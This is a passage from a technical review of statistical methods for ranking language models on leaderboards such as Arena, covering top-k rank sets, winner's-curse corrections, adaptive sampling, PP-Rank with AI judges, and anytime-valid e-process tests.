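A company might want a shortlist of three models without caring about their order. Simultaneous rank sets sort the models into three groups for any k:

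- A model is certainly in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better.
- It is certainly out if its best possible rank is worse than k.
- Otherwise its membership is undecided.

"Certainly" here means that all the statements hold together with 95% confidence. The rank sets cover every model, so the analyst can choose k after seeing the results.

If k is fixed in advance, a smaller correction is enough. A false statement about the top k requires misordering a model that belongs there and one that does not. There are k(K − k) such pairs, and each can be misordered in only one direction. For k = 2 or k = 3 in the example, this gives six one-sided comparisons with a critical value of about 2.32, which corresponds to a gap of 25.5 points. We can place a model in the top k if at least K − k others are at least that far below it, and rule it out if at least k others are at least that far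 above it.

| k | Certainly in, from rank sets | Undecided | Certainly out | Undecided if k was fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B | C, D, E | None |
| 2 | A | B, C | D, E | B, C |
| 3 | A, B | C, D | E | None |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | None | E | None |

For k = 3, C's 28-point lead over D is too small to separate the two models in the simultaneous rank sets, but it is large enough to identify the top three if the analyst chose that question in advance. The analyst could then name A, B and C with 95% confidence. For k = 2, choosing the question in advance does not help, because B and C are only 12 points apart.

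The csranks package, which Chetverikov and colleagues describe, returns a set that contains all of the true top k with the chosen probability. The set includes every model whose best possible rank is k or better. This requires one-sided rank limits for all the models, but in the example it does not lower Tukey's critical value, because every pair must still be tested in both directions. The set for k = 1 is therefore A and B. Chetverikov and colleagues also mention a more direct method, not included in the package, that gave smaller sets in simulations but takes more computation.

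Sargent and colleagues certify language models' top-k membership, pairwise orders and rank sets under a single guarantee. They note that in October 2026 the leader of Arena's mathematics board had a rank range of 1 to 29. Based on that range, the model would be certain to be in the top k only if k were at least 29.

### Top-k tests when scores depend on the prompt

A model's strength may vary with the subject, so a high overall rank does not ensure a high rank on, for example, medical questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, let each Bradley-Terry score change smoothly with the prompt. They then test whether one chosen model is in the top k for every prompt in a subject area:

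1. At each prompt, subtract the (k + 1)-th highest fitted score from the chosen model's score.
2. Take the smallest of these differences over all prompts.
3. Simulate the errors with a multiplier bootstrap. In each simulation, record the largest amount by which the chosen model's error exceeds a rival's, over all rivals and prompts.
4. Certify the model if the smallest difference from step 2 exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated values.

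The test compares the model with the one in place k + 1 because a model that belongs outside the top k has at least k others that are truly as good or better. Its fitted score can be well above that of place k + 1 only if sampling error has put it ahead of at least one of those models.

When scores don't depend on the prompt, the same test requires a lead of 23.7 points in the five-model example. C is 28 points above the fourth-place model, so the test certifies that C is in the top three, provided the analyst chose both C and k in advance. The test is much harder to pass when the result must hold for every prompt, because one weak topic is enough to prevent certification.

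Wang and colleagues also construct a confidence diagram, which is a Hasse diagram of the certified orders, like the earlier one for models A to E. The complete rankings that agree with the diagram form a set that contains the true ranking with 95% probability. Wang and colleagues use a step-down procedure modelled on Romano and Wolf's to certify more orders.

In the five-model example, Tukey's method certifies the order of seven pairs, which leaves 5 of the 120 possible rankings: ABCDE, ABDCE, ACBDE, BACDE and BADCE. All five have A in the top two and D outside it.

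### The winner's curse

The leader's fitted score is likely to be too high, even when the leader is truly the best model, because selecting the highest score favours models with upward errors as well as strong models. This bias is called the winner's curse.

If all five models in the example were equally strong, the leader's fitted score would be about 9 points too high on average, and its lead over the runner-up would average 5 points instead of zero. With 100 equal models and the same standard error for each gap, the leader's score would be about 19 points too high on average, but its average lead would be only 3 points. The bias is small when one model is far ahead, because that model would come first regardless of luck.

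In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias on 14 benchmarks that score each model by its average over a set of tasks. They resampled fewer tasks than each benchmark contains, because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are tied. For each resample, they ranked the models and measured how far the top model's score on the resample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged these differences and scaled the result to the full number of tasks.

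On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowered both scores by 0.9 percentage points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

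Xu and colleagues checked the method by selecting the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Before correction, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of about 2.4 points. The correction reduced the average error to 0.7 points. They warn that the correction can leave some bias or overshoot when the true differences are about as large as the noise.

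### An interval for the leader's score

A corrected interval must account for the leader being chosen using the same data. Simultaneous intervals for all the scores do this because they cover the score of whichever model comes first. But they are wider than necessary when most models have no realistic chance of leading.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed the zoom correction, which adjusts mainly for the close competitors. A simple version finds the margin below the leader's score as follows:

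1. Compute the Bonferroni margin r for all the models still under consideration.
2. Find the model furthest behind the leader. If its gap is at most 4r, stop and use r.
3. Otherwise, remove that model, deduct a small amount from the 5% error allowance to cover it, and return to step 1.

In the example, each score has a standard error of 6.95 points with the average fixed. The Bonferroni margin for five models is 17.9 points. E is 123 points behind the leader, A, which is more than four times that margin, so the procedure removes E and recomputes the margin for the other four models as 17.4 points. D is 65 points behind A, less than four times the new margin, so the procedure stops. The margin below A's score is therefore 17.4 points, and a similar calculation gives a margin of 16.5 points above it. A's corrected interval is about 1033 to 1067, compared with 1036 to 1064 without correction.

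The advantage is larger on long lists. Adding 95 models that each trail A by more than 200 points, with the same standard errors, would raise the ordinary Bonferroni margin to 24.2 points but leave the lower margin here at 17.4.

Zrnic and Fithian also use this margin to find which models could be the best, keeping every model within 2r of the leader. In the example, 2r is 34.7 points, so B stays in the set. Their general method bounds the error in each score separately, while subset selection on the gaps uses the covariance between scores and can exclude B.

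An alternative is to condition on the observed winner and find which true scores are plausible given that this model came first. Zrnic and Fithian note that the resulting intervals have infinite expected length and can be extremely wide when several models are close. Andrews and colleagues reduced this problem with hybrid inference, which combines conditioning with simultaneous intervals. Their method requires normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, which Bradley-Terry scores approximately have in large samples.

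Fresh votes avoid the bias because their errors did not affect which model was chosen as leader. Splitting the existing data has the same effect but leaves fewer votes for each step. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) uses one half of the data to find the plausible winners and the other half to estimate the best value. Using half the data widens an interval by a factor of √2, but having fewer contenders can more than offset this.

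None of these corrections accounts for selection before a model joined the list. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company tested 27 private variants on Arena before publicly releasing one model, which ranked second. If 27 variants were equally strong and had independent errors, the highest score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. Correcting for this would require the results of the unpublished variants.

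### How often the reported winner is the best

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, measured how often the model in first place is the best in the underlying population. It repeatedly resampled the prompts in data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models by benchmark accuracy. The model in first place was the best one 0% to 58% of the time.

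The paper then applied multiple comparisons with the best, using a paired bootstrap that keeps all models' scores on each prompt together. The resulting sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time on synthetic data and six calibrated leaderboard tasks. Many of the benchmarks could not separate their top models, and the 95% sets contained 8 to 35 of them.

These figures measure how often a model other than the best ranks first, but not how much worse that model is. When many models are nearly tied, this happens often, though the top-ranked model may be only slightly less accurate than the best.

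All these figures come from benchmark accuracies, not from votes between pairs of answers. A separate simulation of Chatbot Arena found the same kind of instability in rankings from pairwise preferences. The benchmark study's percentages and set sizes do not apply to Arena, because the number of battles and the gaps between models differ.

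## Adaptive sampling and repeated looks at the leaderboard

The intervals and rank sets so far assume that an analyst collects votes on a schedule fixed in advance and looks at the results once. A public leaderboard uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next, and it publishes new scores while votes are still arriving. Choosing pairs adaptively can bias the estimates and change what a score measures. Checking the scores repeatedly makes it more likely that at least one check will show a false order by chance. The two problems need separate remedies, because an interval that allows for adaptive choice can still fail when people check it every week.

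### Arena's sampling rules

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS chose each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink that pair's interval:

P(next pair is a) ∝ √(Vₐ/nₐ) − √(Vₐ/(nₐ + 1)),

where nₐ is the number of votes the pair already has and Vₐ is an estimated variance. The difference is roughly √Vₐ/(2nₐ^1.5), so the vote count matters most. If two equally close pairs have 100 and 400 votes, the first is about eight times as likely to come next.

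The pair's win rate p matters less. Sargent and colleagues tested this rule with Vₐ set to p(1 − p). With that setting, a pair with a 90% win rate gets only about 18% fewer votes in the long run than an even pair. They also tested a variant of a rule that Arena described in 2025. The variant gives models in the top 30% a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1, and the probability of sampling a pair is proportional to the product of its two weights. Two models in the top 30% therefore meet nine times as often as two models outside it.

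### How earlier votes can bias an estimate

Suppose a newcomer is exactly as good as its opponent. After their first battle, the leaderboard arranges a second with probability 90% if the newcomer won and 10% if it lost. The newcomer has a 50% chance of winning each battle, yet its observed win rate averages 40%, because a win is usually followed by a second battle that it may lose, while a loss usually remains its only result.

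These votes are no longer independent draws from a fixed schedule, because earlier results affect whether later votes happen. Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias in this example. It counts the second battle 1/0.9 times after a win and 10 times after a loss, then divides the weighted wins by two, the number of planned battles, which brings the average to exactly 50%.

However, a single estimate can be far from the true win rate. If the newcomer loses, gets the unlikely second battle and wins it, the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, a win rate of 500%. These errors average out over thousands of votes, provided that no pair's selection probability becomes too small.

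### Normal intervals at a fixed time

At the target scores, each battle's weighted contribution to the likelihood equations has mean zero given everything that happened before it, so the running sum of contributions is a martingale. Contributions from different battles are uncorrelated, because the later one still has mean zero once the earlier one is known. The variance of the sum is then the sum of the variances, as it would be for independent votes.

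A martingale central limit theorem makes the sum approximately normal, as long as no single battle dominates it and its variance settles to a predictable value. According to LMSYS, it is enough for the selection probabilities to stay above a positive minimum, as before, and converge to fixed values. If the fifth and sixth models were exactly tied, a rule that mostly samples the current top five could fail to converge because it might keep switching between them.

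To compute the weights, the platform must record each battle's selection probability. The resulting intervals are valid at one sample size fixed in advance.

### PP-Rank: adding an AI judge

Sargent and colleagues introduced Prediction-Powered Ranking (PP-Rank) in November 2026 to combine expensive human votes with cheap AI judgments under adaptive sampling. The method uses T human votes, N further prompts without votes, and an AI judge that predicts, for any prompt and pair of models, the probability that people prefer the first model's answer.

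For a battle between i and j with result y, let g(y) be the list of numbers with y − pᵢⱼ for model i, the negative of that for model j, and 0 for every other model. The ordinary fit finds the scores at which these lists add up to zero. PP-Rank solves

(1/N) Σₙ Σₐ λₐ g(fₙₐ) + (1/T) Σₜ [g(yₜ) − λₜ g(fₜ)] / πₜ = 0.

The first part runs over the N extra prompts and all pairs a, using the judge's prediction fₙₐ in place of a vote. The second runs over the human battles. For battle t, fₜ is the judge's prediction, πₜ is the probability that the platform chose the pair, and λₜ is that pair's weight λₐ.

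The second part corrects the judge's predictions. Suppose the judge predicts that the first model in a pair wins on 60% of the extra prompts, but in the battles with human votes, people chose that model 5 percentage points less often than the judge predicted. With λ = 1, the corrected win rate is 55%. The two judge terms cancel on average, so even a badly biased judge does not bias the scores in large samples.

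The weight λₐ controls how much the fit relies on the judge for each pair, and setting λₐ = 0 uses only the human votes. PP-Rank estimates the weights that minimise the total variance of the scores, so in large samples this total is no greater than with human votes alone. A good judge also reduces the extra variance from rarely chosen pairs, because the large factor 1/πₜ multiplies only the difference between the vote and the judge's prediction.

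Sargent and colleagues prove that the scores have normal errors in large samples under these assumptions:

- The selection probabilities converge and stay above a positive minimum.
- The platform chooses each pair without knowing how the voter will respond.
- No model beats another with certainty.
- Prompts and preferences are independent over time and come from one fixed population.

A platform can enforce the first two conditions, but the last fails when the same person votes repeatedly or when users' interests shift. The Bradley-Terry model need not be correct, since the target is its best fit with every pair weighted equally. The maximum statistic and the estimated covariance matrix then give simultaneous intervals for the score gaps, and counting the pairwise orders these intervals certify gives rank sets and top-k statements.

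### Experiments with PP-Rank

Sargent and colleagues tested the method on about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from ten language models. They averaged the scores from ten AI judges into one, and simulated human votes using a separate reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Each trial had 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 extra prompts. The main sampling rule picked a random pair of models 10% of the time and otherwise a random pair from the current top five.

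For each of the 45 gaps, coverage is the share of 1,000 trials in which the nominal 90% interval contained the true value. The table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 gaps.

| Sampling rule | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current top five | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena, 2024 | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Arena, 2025 variant | 72% | 88% | 88% |

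The rates of 87% and 88% are consistent with 90%, because the lowest of 45 simulated rates would fall about 2 points below 90% by chance. The unweighted fit works under Arena's 2024 rule because that rule samples pairs almost evenly. It fails under the other rules, probably in large part because the simulated preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so sampling pairs unevenly changes what the fit estimates. Intervals from the AI judge alone missed at least one gap in all or nearly all trials.

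Under the top-five rule, PP-Rank's intervals averaged 48 Elo points wide, compared with 59 for weighted human votes. Its mean squared error was 36% lower, roughly the reduction that 55% more human votes would give. Its fitted order matched the true order in 36% of trials, compared with 29%.

Adaptive sampling can also answer a specific question faster, such as which model is best. Sargent and colleagues sent 90% of battles to pairs with at least one model that might still be first. With 10,000 votes, they correctly certified the winner and excluded all nine other models in 52% of trials, compared with 38% without this targeting. Adding the judge raised the share to 74%.

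The benefit would probably be smaller with real voters. The reward model always scores the same answer to a given prompt higher, but two people may disagree, and no judge can predict the variation in votes that comes from such disagreement.

### Why human sampling of a pair cannot vanish

A platform may want to stop showing weak or expensive models. If a judge reproduced every individual vote, PP-Rank could let the sampling probability of a pair fall to zero. Sargent and colleagues show that noisy human preferences rule this out, because if the probability of choosing a pair tends to zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

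Suppose the platform chooses a pair with probability 1/√t at battle t. After a million battles, the pair has only about 2,000 votes. Halving the error of its directly observed win rate then takes 16 times as many battles instead of the usual four. The theorem concerns the pair's own win rate. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the platform could still estimate the gap from battles with third models.

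A good judge reduces the need for human sampling. In a simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank sampled expensive pairs less often without losing precision. It cut costs by 53% when the judge gave the true preference probabilities, by 14% with a mediocre judge, and by 0.2% with a useless one.

### The effect of repeated looks

If two models are equally strong, a single 95% interval for their gap excludes zero 5% of the time. If an analyst recomputes the interval at ten evenly spaced points as votes accumulate, at least one interval excludes zero about 19% of the time, and with 50 looks, about 32%. An analyst who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to see a false result eventually. Someone who stops collecting votes as soon as the gap looks significant therefore tends to stop on a false result.

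In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Hamed Khosravi and Xiaoming Huo measured how repeated looks affect whole rankings. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 test questions and built rank sets at the 5% level with Holm's procedure. At a single planned look, the sets were wrong in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the test used for each pair. When they recomputed the sets at 200 looks, at least one statement was false in 30% or 51% of runs.

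Error rates are highest when models are exactly tied. When the smallest differences in accuracy were 0.4 percentage points, the error rates at 200 looks fell to 4.6% and 11.7%. In real benchmark results for twenty strong models, repeated looks produced a false statement in at most 4% of runs when the test suited the type of score.

When a leaderboard has a fixed publication schedule, each look can count as another set of comparisons. With weekly updates over a year, the five-model example has 52 × 10 = 520 comparisons, and the Bonferroni critical value is 3.90. After all 4,000 votes, a gap must then exceed 43 Elo points, and five of the ten pairs remain resolved. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because successive looks share most of their votes. For one gap and ten evenly spaced looks, it requires a gap of 2.81 standard errors, while Pocock's 1977 method, which is designed for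 repeated looks and uses the same critical value at each, requires 2.56.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Anytime-valid methods need no schedule of looks. They measure evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler. To test whether A is better than B, the gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fraction λ of current wealth on A at even odds each time the two meet. After battle t the wealth is

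Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × [1 + 2λ(yₜ − ½)],

where yₜ is 1 for a win by A, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + λ, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

Suppose A is no better than B, so that its wins are no more common than its losses. The bets are then fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops. Statisticians call such a process an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 20. The expected final wealth is at most 1, but it is also at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability is at most 1/20. We can therefore reject the hypothesis that A is no better than B at the 5% level if wealth reaches 20, however often anyone checks the results.

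In the five-model example, A has 214 wins and 186 losses against B. With λ = 0.1, the final wealth is 1.1²¹⁴ × 0.9¹⁸⁶, about 2.2, which is weak evidence. A has 268 wins and 132 losses against E, which gives a final wealth of about 113,000.

The gambler may use past votes to change the fraction staked before each battle, which affects only how fast the evidence grows. Staking too much can shrink the gambler's wealth even when A is better. With a stake of 25% on every battle and a true win rate of 53.6%, wealth shrinks by about 1.4% per battle in the long run. Khosravi and Huo therefore divide the starting money among five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50% and use their average wealth. In a simulation of six closely matched models, this method certified 14.0 of the 15 true pairwise orders after 20,000 questions, compared with 7.0 for a fixed stake of 25%.

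The betting test also remains valid when the platform chooses pairs adaptively. The test's wealth changes only when A and B meet, and each bet is fair under the hypothesis however the platform chose the pair. The test therefore needs neither inverse-probability weights nor a minimum selection probability. It does require each new vote to be fair under the hypothesis, given the earlier votes. If one person who favors A cast 32 straight votes for it, betting 10% of current wealth on A each time would turn one unit into 21, even if voters in general had no preference.

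### SERPANT: continuous monitoring of battles

A leaderboard of K models has K(K − 1) hypotheses of the form "i beats j at most half the time", one for each direction of each pair. The Bonferroni correction raises the required wealth from 20 to K(K − 1)/0.05, which is 400 for five models and about 3.6 million for 427. The number of battles needed is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the required wealth, so reaching 3.6 million takes about five times as many battles as reaching 20.

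SERPANT (Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing) applies this correction to human votes on language models. Gu, Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026). SERPANT keeps an e-process for each ordered pair and certifies an order when that process reaches the Bonferroni threshold. The chance of ever certifying a false order is then at most 5%. Voting on a pair can stop once its order is certified, which saves votes for other pairs.

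SERPANT then applies transitivity to the certified orders, so four certified orders between neighbours could determine the order of all ten pairs in the five-model example. A tournament-based sampling strategy uses past outcomes to choose the next comparisons, and an extension identifies the top k models.

Only the transitivity step assumes that preferences contain no cycles. In the earlier cycle of X, Y and Z, the pairwise tests would eventually certify all three results correctly, but extending those results by transitivity would rank X above itself. That contradiction would at least reveal the cycle, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit with an even schedule would show a three-way tie.

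The pairwise tests do not use indirect evidence. With 400 battles per pair and a stake of 10%, final wealth exceeds 400 for only three of the ten pairs, all wins over E. Closely matched neighbours need many battles even when the sampling concentrates on them. Certifying B above C, a gap of 12 points, would take about 10,000 direct battles on average with the best possible stake.

SERPANT outputs a partial order, whereas *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) aims for a complete ranking by using e-processes inside a sorting algorithm. The method also actively selects prompts and adjusts each comparison's share of the allowed error.

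Methods like SERPANT assume that prompts are independent draws from one population. This assumption can fail when an evaluator runs a fixed set of questions. Suppose X always beats Y on the first 50 questions and always loses on the next 50. The two models are equal overall, but a gambler who starts with 1 unit and stakes 10% of their current wealth on X each time would have 117 units after 50 questions and would wrongly declare X better. The same error could occur on a live leaderboard if the mix of prompts changed during collection.

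Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found false certifications of this kind in simulations. Their method, BB-EDGE, reports only after complete runs of the benchmark and sets its stakes in proportion to each block's share of the questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ordered 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two runs. BB-EDGE's guarantee covers random variation when the same models answer the same questions again, not performance on new questions.

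### Rank confidence sequences for shared test questions

*Rank Confidence Sequences* provides rank sets that hold for every model at every look, but only when all models answer the same questions and each answer gets a score. It does not apply to Arena's battles, because they give no average score on common questions and their results can form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The method also does not allow the next question to be chosen based on earlier results.

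For each ordered pair, a gambler bets that the first model will outscore the second on the next question. The method then tests whole orderings, as in closed testing:

1. List every possible ordering of the models, including ties.
2. For each ordering, average the wealths that should stay small if it were true. For the ordering C, B, A, these are the wealths from betting on A over B, A over C and B over C.
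3. Eliminate the ordering permanently once this average reaches 20.
4. Report only the ranks and orders that agree with all the remaining orderings.

The average of several e-processes is still an e-process even when they depend strongly on one another, as they may here because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the rest. The true ordering therefore has at least a 95% probability of never being rejected, however many times the leaderboard is checked. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, the method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

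Testing orderings gives only a small gain over Bonferroni. With identical wealths, it certified about 7% more true orders after 500 simulated questions and at most 3% more after 4,000. Eight models already have 545,835 possible orderings, so for longer lists Khosravi and Huo use integer programming or a faster shortcut that never certifies fewer orders than Bonferroni.

The shortcut was applied to results for 395 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions. Halfway through the evaluation, it had certified 86% of the true orders, but only 50% of those among the twenty best models. It can also stop testing a model once the analyst's question about that model is answered. Determining whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three required 6.2% of a full evaluation, because most models were far from third place.

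### The price of continuous validity

An anytime guarantee requires more data than a single planned test. In the five-model example, one planned test of A against B with the Bonferroni correction needs about 1,500 direct battles for an even chance of success. A gambler using the ideal stake of about 7% would need about 2,000, or 30% more. Dividing the money among five gamblers, one of whom uses that stake, raises the figure to at most 2,600. For the same gap among 100 models, the ideal stake requires only about 16% more data than the planned test, because correcting for many pairs increases the number of battles both methods need.

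Early stopping can offset this disadvantage. With the ideal stake, comparing A with E takes about 100 battles on average, which leaves about 300 of the 400 planned for that pair to use on more closely matched pairs.

The table shows how many of the ten pairs each approach resolves after 400 battles per pair.

| Looks allowed | Evidence for each pair | Method | Resolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, planned | All battles, joint fit | Tukey | 7 |
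| 52, planned | All battles, joint fit | Bonferroni | 5 |
| One, planned | Direct battles only | Exact tests | 5 |
| Any number | Direct battles only | Betting, 10% stake | 3 |

Leaving out indirect evidence loses as many pairs here as allowing looks at any time. A joint fit may therefore work better for a leaderboard with an even schedule and a modest number of planned updates, provided that the normal approximation holds at every update.

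Khosravi and Huo found a smaller loss of power from allowing repeated looks when all models answer the same test questions. In simulations with six models and two tied pairs, single-look confidence sets certified an average of 12.98 of the 13 true orders after 2,000 questions, while their anytime method, which allows repeated looks, certified 12.79. On real benchmarks, single-look methods were ahead by up to 8 percentage points after a quarter of the questions. By the halfway point, the anytime method matched or beat the strongest single-look method on five of six benchmarks. It led after that partly because it takes into account how few questions remain, which the single-look methods do not.

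### Models that join later

Leaderboards constantly add models, but the methods above require a fixed list of models from the start. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, adding a model changes the set of possible orderings and the average wealth for each one. Khosravi and Huo suggest either reserving part of the allowed error for future models or using online closed testing, which accepts new hypotheses as they arrive. Fischer and Ramdas proved in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) that an online closed testing procedure must use e-values, the one-time counterparts of e-processes, if no other procedure uniformly improves on it.

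Pairwise tests like SERPANT's can use a simple rule to reserve some of the error allowance for models that join later. The k-th model to join gets an allowance of 0.05/(k(k − 1)), divided equally among its 2(k − 1) ordered pairs with earlier models. These allowances add up to at most 5%, however many models join. A pair that includes the k-th model and an earlier one then requires wealth of 2k(k − 1)²/0.05. For the 427th model, this is about 3.1 billion instead of 3.6 million, so its comparisons need about 45% more battles than they would on a list of 427 models fixed in advance.

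Adding a model can also shift the target gap between two existing models if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, because PP-Rank gives every pair equal weight. This happened to X and Y when the copy of Z was added. An analyst would then have to state which list of models each published gap refers to. The hypothesis that A beats B at most half the time does not depend on the other models, so evidence about it carries over unchanged when the list grows.

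## How much of published model rankings is statistically resolved

A ranked list gives every model its own place, but the data behind it usually establish only part of that order.

### Arena's overall and category boards

In a snapshot of Arena's overall text board from about 22 November 2026, the first two models had rank spreads of 1 to 3, and the third had a spread of 1 to 8. The spreads widened quickly further down, where the scores were closer together. The tenth model had a spread of 4 to 21 and the twentieth had a spread of 11 to 32, and their scores differed by only 10 points.

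The same three models led one of Arena's category boards, where each had about 14% as many votes as on the overall board. The leader's margin of error was ±25 points instead of ±10, but its rank spread was still 1 to 3 because it led the fourth model by 47 points, compared with 19 on the overall board. Having fewer votes affected lower-ranked models more. The tenth model had a rank spread of 3 to 30, and the twentieth had one of 9 to 55.

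The spreads also show how many pairs the score intervals separate, because each model's best rank reflects how many intervals lie entirely above its own. The sum of those numbers for the first ten models is the number of separated pairs among them.

| Models | Pairs | Separated, overall board | Separated, category board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 45 | 16 (36%) | 14 (31%) |
| Top 20 | 190 | 89 (47%) | 82 (43%) |
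| Top 50 | 1,225 | 685 (56%) | 456 (37%) |
| Top 100 | 4,950 | 3,694 (75%) | 2,541 (51%) |

These counts come from Arena's overlap rule, which does not correct for the number of models. A Bonferroni correction for all 90,951 pairs requires a gap of 5.0 standard errors. If the errors in different scores are uncorrelated, about eight of the 45 pairs in the overall top ten pass, half as many as under Arena's rule. Six of the eight involve the second-placed model, which has nearly five times as many votes as the leader and so a narrower interval.

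If the goal is only to identify the best model, the one-sided Bonferroni critical value with 426 rivals is 3.7. Under the same assumption about the errors, subset selection keeps the top three models and possibly the fourth, which falls almost exactly on the threshold. The votes are therefore enough to rule out more than 420 models as the best, but not to determine which of the remaining three or four is best.

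Rankings in some categories are much less clear. In mathematics, the leader's rank range in October was 1 to 29. On 22 November, Arena's mathematics board had 726,401 votes on 410 models, about 8% of the overall total. Gemini 4 Argon led by 7 points, and the fifteenth model was 33 points behind it. If every model had a margin of ±17 points, the leader's interval would overlap those of the next 14 models.

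Ranks are less certain when models have very few votes. In December 2025, a smaller Arena category had 274,108 votes on 265 models. Its leader scored 1,513 ± 34 from 326 votes, with a rank spread of 1 to 13. The tenth-place model had a rank spread of 1 to 52.

Leaving out ties hardly changes the spreads. On Arena's board without ties, the overall leader had 23% fewer votes, and its margin of error grew from ±10 to ±13 points. Its lead over the fourth-ranked model also grew, from 19 to 24 points, so the evidence for that lead stayed about as strong.

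### How many votes a small gap needs

In the balanced five-model design, a gap has a standard error of 11.0 × √(400/m) Elo points when each pair has m battles. An interval with critical value z has an 80% chance of excluding zero if the true gap is z + 0.84 standard errors, because a normal error falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. For a true gap of g points, this gives

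m ≈ 48,300 × ((z + 0.84)/g)².

The table compares a single planned comparison, with z = 1.96, and Tukey's method for all ten gaps, with z = 2.73.

| True gap | Win rate | Battles per pair, one comparison | Battles per pair, all ten gaps | Total battles, all ten gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 53.6% | 606 | 984 | 9,840 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 3,790 | 6,150 | 61,500 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 15,200 | 24,600 | 246,000 |

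Resolving a 5-point gap with Tukey's method would take about 60 times as many votes as the example's 4,000.

On a long list with an even schedule, each model needs about 241,000 × ((z + 0.84)/g)² battles. Although Arena's schedule is uneven, the same approximation gives margins of 10.4 and 4.7 points for the overall top two, close to the ±10 and ±5 that Arena prints. If the leader's true advantage over the runner-up were 7 points, a single planned comparison would need about 39,000 votes for each model, but the two had 4,273 and 20,779.

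Correcting for every pair among 427 models raises the requirement to about 82,000 battles per model for a 10-point gap and 330,000 for a 5-point gap. The whole board would need about 18 million and 70 million votes, respectively, while Arena had 9.2 million in November. Repeated votes by the same people would raise these requirements further.

### What splitting a board into categories costs

Splitting a board into categories leaves fewer votes for each comparison and adds more comparisons. Suppose the 4,000 votes in the five-model example fall evenly into ten separate categories. Each pair then has 40 battles per category, and the standard error of a gap rises from 11.0 to 34.7 points. The family grows from 10 gaps to 100, which raises the Bonferroni critical value from 2.81 to 3.48. Together, they raise the gap needed for significance from 31 to 121 points. If the true gaps were the same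 in every category, only the 123-point gap between A and E would exceed this threshold, and the estimated gap would exceed it in only about half of the categories.

Most of the increase in the required gap comes from having fewer votes. Dividing the votes by ten multiplies the gap by 3.2, while testing more comparisons multiplies it by only 1.24. With 427 models, going from one board to ten raises the critical value only from 5.0 to 5.4.

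Ignoring the extra comparisons can still mislead readers, because a developer can advertise whichever category puts its model first. If all five models were equally strong in every category, each would have an 89% chance of finishing first in at least one of the ten categories.

Categories are most useful when the models' relative strength varies by task. A model that trails by 10 points overall may lead by 100 on one kind of prompt, and even a small category may have enough votes to resolve a gap that large. Prompts can also belong to several categories, so one vote can count toward more than one leaderboard.

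### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues avoid fitting each category separately by modelling a score as a baseline plus adjustments for the prompt's features:

sᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + xᵀβᵢ.

Here x lists ten category tags, each 1 if the tag applies to the prompt and 0 otherwise. The coefficients in βᵢ show how much each tag raises or lowers model i's score. For ten models, this requires 99 free parameters, compared with 9 in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

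One study selected ten widely used models from a public Arena dataset of about 140,000 comparisons and used the maximum statistic to build marginal 95% rank sets for prompts with a single tag. This gave 100 sets, one for each combination of model and tag.

| Category | Average number of ranks in a set | Models whose set includes first place |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5.3 | 4 |
| Domain knowledge | 5.8 | 5 |
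| Creativity | 6.0 | 2 |
| Math | 6.7 | 6 |
| Creative writing | 7.0 | 6 |
| Real world | 7.0 | 4 |
| Complexity | 7.1 | 5 |
| Specificity | 7.4 | 1 |
| Problem solving | 7.6 | 8 |
| Technical accuracy | 7.6 | 6 |

On average, a set contained 6.75 of the ten possible ranks. Only two sets contained a single rank, which was first for Grok-4 on specificity and last for Amazon Nova-pro on creativity. Three sets contained all ten ranks and so gave no information about the model's place.

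Avelar Menendez and colleagues describe ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as robust generalists because their estimated ranks are in the top five for every tag. The rank sets support this description less strongly, since each model's set extends to seventh place or lower for six of the ten tags.
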